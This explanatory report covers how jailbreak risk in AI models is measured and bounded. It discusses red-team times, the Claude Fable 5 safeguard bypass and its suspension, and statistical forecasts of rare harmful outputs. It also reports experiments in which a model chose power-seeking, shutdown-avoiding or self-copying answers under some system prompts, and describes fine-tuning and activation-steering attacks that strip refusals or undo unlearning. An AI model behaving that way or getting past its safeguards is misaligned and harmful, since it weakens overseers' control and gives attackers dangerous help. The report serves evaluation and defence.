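Cunningham and colleagues do not name the experts, but they thank the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), among others, for red-teaming versions of the system. AISI is a government body that tests models from most of the leading developers. It measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found one for every system it had tested.

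AISI's best-known comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. Red-teamers needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for the later one. AISI attributes the progress on biological misuse to extra layers of safeguards, such as classifiers, and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

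The two times measure different tasks, however. For the earlier system, the red-teamers only had to find and apply a public attack, but for the later one they had to invent an attack. Seven hours is therefore how long the first finder needed, not how long it takes to copy a published jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop such an attack.

The 40-fold rise is also not typical of AI systems in general. Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, gives other comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others 5 hours. Models whose files anyone can download were much easier to attack, because the attacker can remove the guardrails. Davies calls time "a pretty rough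 metric" and expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improve.

Greater capability alone does little to make a model resist attacks. In data from a public competition, AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. Resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into safeguards, and they have put the most effort into safeguards against biological weapons. A red team's result in that area is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model would resist attacks in another.

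AISI does not name the two systems, so we can't compare its findings directly with those from Anthropic's bounty. But Davies says his team worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers and found a number of attacks.

### Other models in 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A few months later, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps.

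Six hours is close to the seven hours of 2025, but one figure concerns cyberattacks and the other biology, so the similarity does not show that progress has stalled. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. AISI therefore has a figure only for the earlier safeguards.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had a universal jailbreak, which elicited help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They also mention a study by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. They do not say how many hours either search took, but if simple combinations are enough, many ordinary users could carry out the attacks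 on those two models. For the later GPT-6 Astra, AISI has published an evaluation of unauthorised attacks the model carried out in simulations, which is a different problem from jailbreaks.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, both were unavailable because of a reported jailbreak.

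The published accounts give less detail about the search for jailbreaks before this launch than about the classifier tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as the strongest the company had applied. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. But *Redeploying Fable 5* does not report how many hours people spent on red-teaming, and readers cannot work that out from the number of staff.

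SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with prompts shortly after launch, which Anthropic denied. The more important claim came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic, their prompts got past the model's safeguards and had it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

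After learning of Amazon's report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. A US official confirmed the order, but the government's reasoning is known mainly through Anthropic, which said that the concern was a possible way around the limits on cybersecurity tasks and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

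Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

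Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, was also unimpressed by the alleged jailbreak. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some, and asked them to review it for security issues. Defenders make this request every day, and Moussouris argued that the export controls harmed American cyber defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also call the jailbreak "alleged", but they cite the incident in arguing that even narrow jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk areas.

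Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because less capable models could also find the flaws in the test code. The comparison therefore cannot show what the same prompts would have got from Fable 5 on code whose flaws only a more capable model could find. It also does not show that the safeguards worked, because they let through something Anthropic had meant to block.

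Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. If 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and people who find that it no longer works can try variations.

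The drawback was more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026) describes user complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the negotiations had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, they disagreed with others in the department who had considered the old safeguards inadequate.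 DeepLearning.AI, an education company, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, and argues that if they do, companies need to know in advance what standard they must meet.

It is hard to tell from this episode whether outsiders find what developers miss. Amazon's researchers found a bypass that Anthropic had to fix. They either found it within three days of the launch or had help from earlier access as one of Anthropic's partners. But Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks, and the bypass was far from universal.

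### Jailbreaks and hours that nobody counts

All these figures leave out jailbreaks that their finders kept secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and such users are unlikely to tell the developer what worked.

People who want to report a jailbreak may have no good way to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign agreements that stop them from publishing findings without consent. Anthropic's agreement applies even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.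 Developers also grade the reports themselves, and they have a reason to avoid calling a jailbreak universal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the issue, since they search for jailbreaks and want better terms for people who do, but the restrictions they quote are in the companies' own rules.

Public claims can also be exaggerated, as Anthropic says the hacker's claim about Fable 5 was. The number of jailbreaks reported in the news could therefore be higher or lower than the number that work.

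These cases also lack an estimate of how long users spent searching for jailbreaks. Anthropic could estimate the hours spent on its public challenge because everyone who used the site was trying to jailbreak the model. In ordinary use, people looking for jailbreaks are mixed in with millions of other users.

This makes it hard to interpret an absence of reported jailbreaks after release. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had had access for only three days by then, and it took five days for anyone to pass all the levels of the 2025 challenge. Assuming users would have reported any universal jailbreak they found, the 95% upper limit on the rate of discovery is one per 333 hours of search if they spent 1,000 hours looking, and one per 33,000 hours if they spent 100,000.

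## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how close the model came to failing. One model might give a harmful answer to a certain request once in 1,000 tries, and another once in a million. If testers ask each model once, both will almost certainly refuse, and the results will look the same. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure these probabilities and use them to forecast failures in a deployment far larger than the test.

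### Measuring near misses

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 sampled answers to a query contain usable instructions for a poison, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.3%. Every query has such a probability, so researchers can rank queries by how likely they are to produce a failure, even if the test produced none.

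Jones and colleagues define three measures of the risk from *n* queries in deployment. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them, or roughly the success rate of the best jailbreak that turns up. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, so it counts only queries that fail routinely. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once. If the queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

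aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

These measures can differ greatly. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The worst-query risk matters to an attacker who needs reliable answers to many questions, but a developer who can't accept even one leaked recipe has to look at the aggregate risk.

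### The Gumbel-tail forecast

All three measures depend heavily on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Define *Q*(*n*) so that one query in *n* has an elicitation probability above it. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of *Q*(100) and a rough one of *Q*(1,000), but it gives no direct information about *Q*(1,000,000). To estimate that, the developer needs a rule for how *Q*(*n*) grows with *n*.

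Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out the very small probabilities. A *p* of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, a *p* of 0.001 has −1.93, and a *p* of 0.5 has 0.37.

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share lies close to a straight line:

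log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this shape. The argument for expecting the Gumbel type in particular is only an analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so the method depends on how well it works in practice.

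The developer fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. To forecast further out, let *Q*_ψ(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition, *S* equals 1/*n* at that score, so

−log *n* = *a* · *Q*_ψ(*n*) + *b*, and therefore *Q*_ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Since −log *p* = exp(−ψ), the same result in terms of probabilities is

−log *Q*(*n*) = exp(*b*/*a*) · *n*^(1/*a*).

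This is a power law. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor.

For a simple example with two points instead of ten, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a *p* above 0.001. Then −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it reaches 5.18 at 10,000 queries, which means one query in 10,000 would have a *p* above about 0.006.

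| Queries | Forecast worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 42% |
| 1 million | 5% | over 99% |

The aggregate risks count only the most dangerous 1% of queries, because the example leaves the rest unspecified. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries would probably find no harmful answers, but a million queries would almost certainly produce at least one. The same line also gives the behaviour frequency, since about one query in 7 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%.

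Jones and colleagues print the formula for *Q*_ψ(*n*) with log *n* − *b*, but the derivation gives log *n* + *b*, so the minus sign appears to be a mistake. In the example, where *a* is about −8.0 and *b* about −22.4, the printed formula would give 97% at 1,000 queries instead of 0.1%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign.

### How accurate the forecasts were

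For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each question, all meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

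The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the test scores. Its forecast for the most dangerous queries depends mostly on ordinary ones. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
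| Behaviour frequency, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, but the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method therefore usually gives a reasonable answer but occasionally a terrible one, and the developer can't tell which from the forecast. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

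The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%. A developer who knew *Q*(*n*) exactly would underestimate the worst of *n* queries about 63% of the time, since that is the chance that at least one of them exceeds a level that one in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method should underestimate only half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method leans further towards overestimates than they suggest. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this lean to the fit, which treats the highest test scores as slightly more common than they typically are. They also warn against relying on the bias as a safety margin, because its size varies from case to case.

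Estimating an elicitation probability by sampling can take thousands of answers per query, so in most of these experiments Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. For the behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a key word within that sentence. A model could give the same information in many other words.

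They therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained the key word. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47. When the worst query had an elicitation probability below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method forecast the rise three quarters of the time. This experiment is closer to real jailbreaking, and the results are encouraging, but the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 queries. Sampling also detects only fairly large probabilities, for which errors in powers of ten tend to be smaller.

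The misaligned choices in the table came from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own files elsewhere. Here the queries varied in their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular product. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 of these prompts, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose the misaligned answer under the worst of them. When no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were larger, at 0.19 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.28 for the log-normal. The two methods did about equally well on scores averaged over ten questions. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it is free to act.

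A red team could use the forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues imagined a team choosing whether to generate attacks with Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Sonnet costing 10 to 100 times as much per query. Using forecasts from a small sample of each model's attacks, the team would have made the better choice in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% if it had always picked the model that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it would have chosen correctly 79% of the time.

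### When the test lacks the dangerous kind of query

The forecasts correct for scale but not for a shift in distribution. They also do not cover attackers who adapt, such as a user who revises a prompt after each refusal, because the simulated attackers wrote every query without seeing the model's replies.

The fit also depends on only ten scores, and the highest has the most influence on the line's slope. In the two-point example, the forecast worst-query risk at a million queries is 5%. If the top query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast would be 1.4%, and if it had 0.002, the forecast would be 15%. At a billion queries, the same two values would give 9% and 56%. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts that extrapolated by a factor of up to about 1,000. They think their forecasts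 could extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million.

A more serious problem can arise even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to a rare type that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line describes only the other queries. The forecast at a million queries could then be 5%, even though about 20 of those queries would each have a 50% chance of success.

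Schwarzer and Niekum constructed a case like this with a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Most prompts came from four families of jailbreak templates, but 0.32% came from an automated search that optimised prompts against the model. Test sets of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised prompts, deployment sets of 891 usually contained some, and the forecasts were too low. When they also drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

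These prompts were designed to defeat the forecast, so they can't show how often it fails in practice. Prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots, are better evidence. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model would begin its answer to a WildChat prompt marked as toxic with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

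The same method usually overestimates in one paper and underestimates in the other, probably because the prompts differed in variety. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each substance from one set of instructions, or two in the sampling experiment, so the queries were probably quite similar. Real users send a mixture, in which a few unusual prompts can be much more dangerous than the rest. If this explains the difference, the results on real prompts are the better guide to deployment, although they concern offensive first words, a much milder failure than help with a weapon.

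A better formula would not solve this, because no forecast from common prompts can work if a model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting deployment results from test results. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password game. A gentler version, which barely changed the model, cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts.

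Such training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In a trial without protection against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks changes that would raise a prompt's risk. However, the experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The training also needs a large sample of the dangerous prompts, so it too offers no protection against attacks that nobody has thought of.

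Jones and colleagues suggest also applying their method to queries during deployment. The developer could then update the forecast as users changed their behaviour, instead of relying on a test from before release.

### Importance sampling

All these forecasts need elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are small. If a query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, then 500 sampled answers have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They sample from an altered model that misbehaves often and then correct the estimate for the alteration.

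Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the original model's internal activations, which weakens its tendency to refuse. For each harmful answer the altered model gives, they calculate a weight, which is the original model's probability of giving exactly that answer divided by the altered model's. They estimate the original model's elicitation probability by adding up the weights and dividing by the number of samples. For example, if the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in five, the original does so one time in 10,000, and every harmful answer has the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 samples there would be about 100 harmful answers, and 100 × 0.0005/500 gives the correct 0.0001. In practice the weights vary, and if they vary too much, a few answers dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore keep the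 altered model as close as they can to the original, for instance by switching back to the original after the first part of an answer.

Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A single try per question can miss many failures. On 313 harmful questions, none of which contained a jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 random samples per question, 74% of the questions had produced at least one harmful answer.

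Small changes in wording also affected the results. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's elicitation probability was about one in a million, but the most successful rewrite raised it to 19%. A developer who measures one wording precisely can still be badly wrong about how the model will respond when users phrase the same question differently.

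Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten questions to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%, with good results. This is easier than forecasting deployment, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every question must have had versions in both. The method also requires a language model to judge which answers are harmful and access to the tested model's internals, which a developer has but an outside tester may not. So far, they have tried it only on small models that answer a single message without a long chain of reasoning.

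### Low-probability estimation

Angell and colleagues hold the query fixed and ask how often the model's random choice of words leads to harm. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, remove the randomness from the answers and ask how often a random input produces a particular output. They call this problem *low-probability estimation*.

Wu and Hilton studied three very small language models and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of English words. The target outputs were single tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To establish the correct probabilities, they ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 inputs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

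One group of methods used importance sampling on the inputs. They searched for inputs that produced the rare output, sampled those more often, and corrected the estimate for the oversampling. The other group, called activation extrapolation, used the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often activations would reach values that produce the rare output. The best of these methods split each set of activations into two parts, assumed that the parts vary independently, and paired every first part with every second part. This turns the activations from 65,000 real inputs into about 4 billion artificial sets.

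Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, so it is at least as hard as red-teaming. If the search misses a jailbreak, the estimate leaves it out. Activation extrapolation needs no examples. Wu and Hilton illustrate this advantage with a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. But we can easily calculate how often that output should occur by treating the function as random.

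Schwarzer and Niekum point out another drawback of importance sampling. It deliberately causes many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. Jones and colleagues add that a search for failures may find some that are too rare ever to occur in deployment.

In principle, a low enough estimate of the failure rate in testing can also imply a low failure rate in deployment, even if the distribution shifts. If a model fails on at most a share *ε* of the test distribution, and no input is more than *R* times as common in deployment as in the test, then the failure rate in deployment is at most *R* × *ε*. Wu and Hilton suggest a related approach, which is to choose a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive in deployment.

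For jailbreaks, however, *R* can be enormous. In the earlier example of a rare phrasing that someone posts online, *R* is a million. To guarantee a failure rate below one in 10 million after such a change, the developer would have to show that *ε* is below one in 10 trillion. That is 10,000 times smaller than the lowest probability Wu and Hilton tried to estimate in their tiny models.

### Newer methods and the choice of inputs

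Several papers extend these methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another way to estimate Wu and Hilton's probabilities from internal activations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to benchmarks on which models make almost no mistakes. The method learns which inputs are likely to cause errors and concentrates on them. It measures error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%.

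Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's answers alone, so their method also works on commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method works in stages. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of its prompts and the next stage samples new prompts from that region, four stages reach failures with a probability of one in 10,000, while each stage has to estimate only a probability of one in ten. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, a failure that is costly but doesn't involve harmful help.

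Eshra and colleagues build their prompts from random numbers and the vocabulary of a second language model so that they can define an exact probability. Their estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, and the researchers say readers should treat the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Replayed user conversations are much more realistic, but they contain too few very rare failures to measure directly how often those failures occur.

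*SCARCE* (2026) deals with jailbreaks and has the same lack of realistic inputs. It notes that a well-known public collection contains only about 200 distinct kinds of harmful request, and it considers its own dataset too narrow to represent real users, even after expanding it to about 2,000 with variations. It therefore lets the developer choose what share of users attempt jailbreaks, and multiplies the estimated risk by that share. If the developer assumes that one user in 1,000 is an attacker and the true share is one in 100, the estimate will be ten times too low, however precise the rest of the method is.

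## Setting limits that hold even if a jailbreak is found

A forecast of how soon users will find a jailbreak is reliable only if the test prompts resemble what users will try. A developer can rely less on such forecasts by limiting how much harm a jailbreak could do. One way is to show that the model can't help much with serious harm even without safeguards. A developer can also restrict who uses the model, or block a wide enough range of requests, including harmless ones, that a partial bypass reaches only the harmless ones.

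### Testing the model without safeguards

A jailbreak gets a model to use abilities it already has but doesn't add new ones. If the helpful-only version of a model can't usefully help a poisoner, a jailbroken version shouldn't be able to either, no matter how many people search for jailbreaks or how skilled they are.

Tests of the released model can't support this argument, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have answered. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the version with safeguards scored zero because it refused. A version the researchers had trained to comply, and to do better at biology, scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

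A helpful-only test can still set the limit too low. The true limit is the best result anyone could get from the model with any prompt and any tools, but testers see only the results they get with their own. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, gave the small model Llama 3 8B a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology. The model scored 70% with ordinary prompts and 75% with the best of five prompt-based attacks, so testers who used only ordinary prompts would have underestimated it slightly.

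Users can also add tools after release. Wallace and colleagues note that web browsing had substantially improved earlier results on biological risk, and that other researchers had gotten better results from models by dividing a task among several agents. A helpful-only model's result at release indicates the most the model can do only with the tools available then, so a cautious developer would want that result to fall well short of the dangerous level.

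Capability tests no longer show that the most capable models are too weak to cause serious harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, has capability levels called High and Critical. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated a model as High in February 2026, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's own assessments show Claude Fable 5 could give a weapon maker significant help.

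*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a developer cannot argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability once tests have confirmed that capability. It instead uses the helpful-only results as the starting point for a risk model.

### Training the model to do its worst

Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Users can then train it further, or *fine-tune* it, so a test of its worst behaviour has to include fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without reducing its general abilities.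 They also trained it to use a web browser for biology tasks and to solve security puzzles.

The extra training substantially improved the model's performance in biology, but it still did worse than OpenAI's o3 without safeguards on all but one of the company's main biology tests, where it won by one point. On four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models did about equally well. In cybersecurity the training barely helped, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the same about the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss.

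Repeated attempts could partly make up for the model's weak cyber results. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker can make that many attempts when looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software, but hundreds of failures on someone else's live system would attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have missed the model's true limit. Their training sets were small and contained no real unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But none of the additional methods they tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points, which suggests that an attacker using 2025 methods would not have got much further, though one with the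 tools of late 2026 might.

A developer could also try to lower the limit by removing dangerous knowledge from the model. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, but the model's biology scores were no lower than those of a comparable model trained without the cut. Che and colleagues tested eight methods of *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge after training, on Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover the knowledge with prompts or by tampering with the model's weights or internal activations. The table gives scores for four of the methods on a test where the original model scored 70% and guessing would score about 25%.

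| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

RR left the knowledge in the model, though a tester using only prompts would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. Fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 training steps on at most 128 examples. TAR held up better, but it left the model hardly able to write fluently.

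Che and colleagues therefore propose tampering as a test even for models whose weights stay secret. A developer could test a model with stronger attacks than users can carry out, just as engineers design buildings for heavier loads than they expect. In 64 of 65 versions of the model, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also tried attacks that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat them in 60 of the 65 versions.

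Because of the five exceptions, this is a cautious estimate, not a guaranteed limit. All 65 versions also came from the same small model, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

### Restricting access

When fewer people can use a model, fewer can search for jailbreaks. In the earlier example, 100,000 members of the public had a 99.3% chance of finding one. If only 1,000 people have access and each searches for as long as before, the chance is about 5%. Any jailbreak they find is useful to at most 1,000 people, all of whom the developer has checked.

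This works only if the public has no access to the model in any form. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report, chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned a wide release for February 2026 but delayed it by four months to develop safeguards.

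In June, Anthropic then released Fable 5, a safeguarded version of the same model as Mythos 5, to the public. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give anyone much of what Mythos 5 gives vetted partners, minus any performance the model loses under the jailbreak. Restricting Mythos 5 doesn't prevent this, but Mythos 5 does give defenders another way to get the model's help, which makes it easier for Anthropic to justify strict safeguards on Fable 5.

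Access to Mythos has since widened. After the June suspension, the US government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists three ways to get access: a verification programme for cybersecurity, another for life sciences, and a security product for business customers. General users still cannot access it. By the start of December, verified security teams in the US public sector could also use it on a government cloud service.

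Similarly, OpenAI released Astra widely in September but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well OpenAI chose the testers. OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of its access programme.

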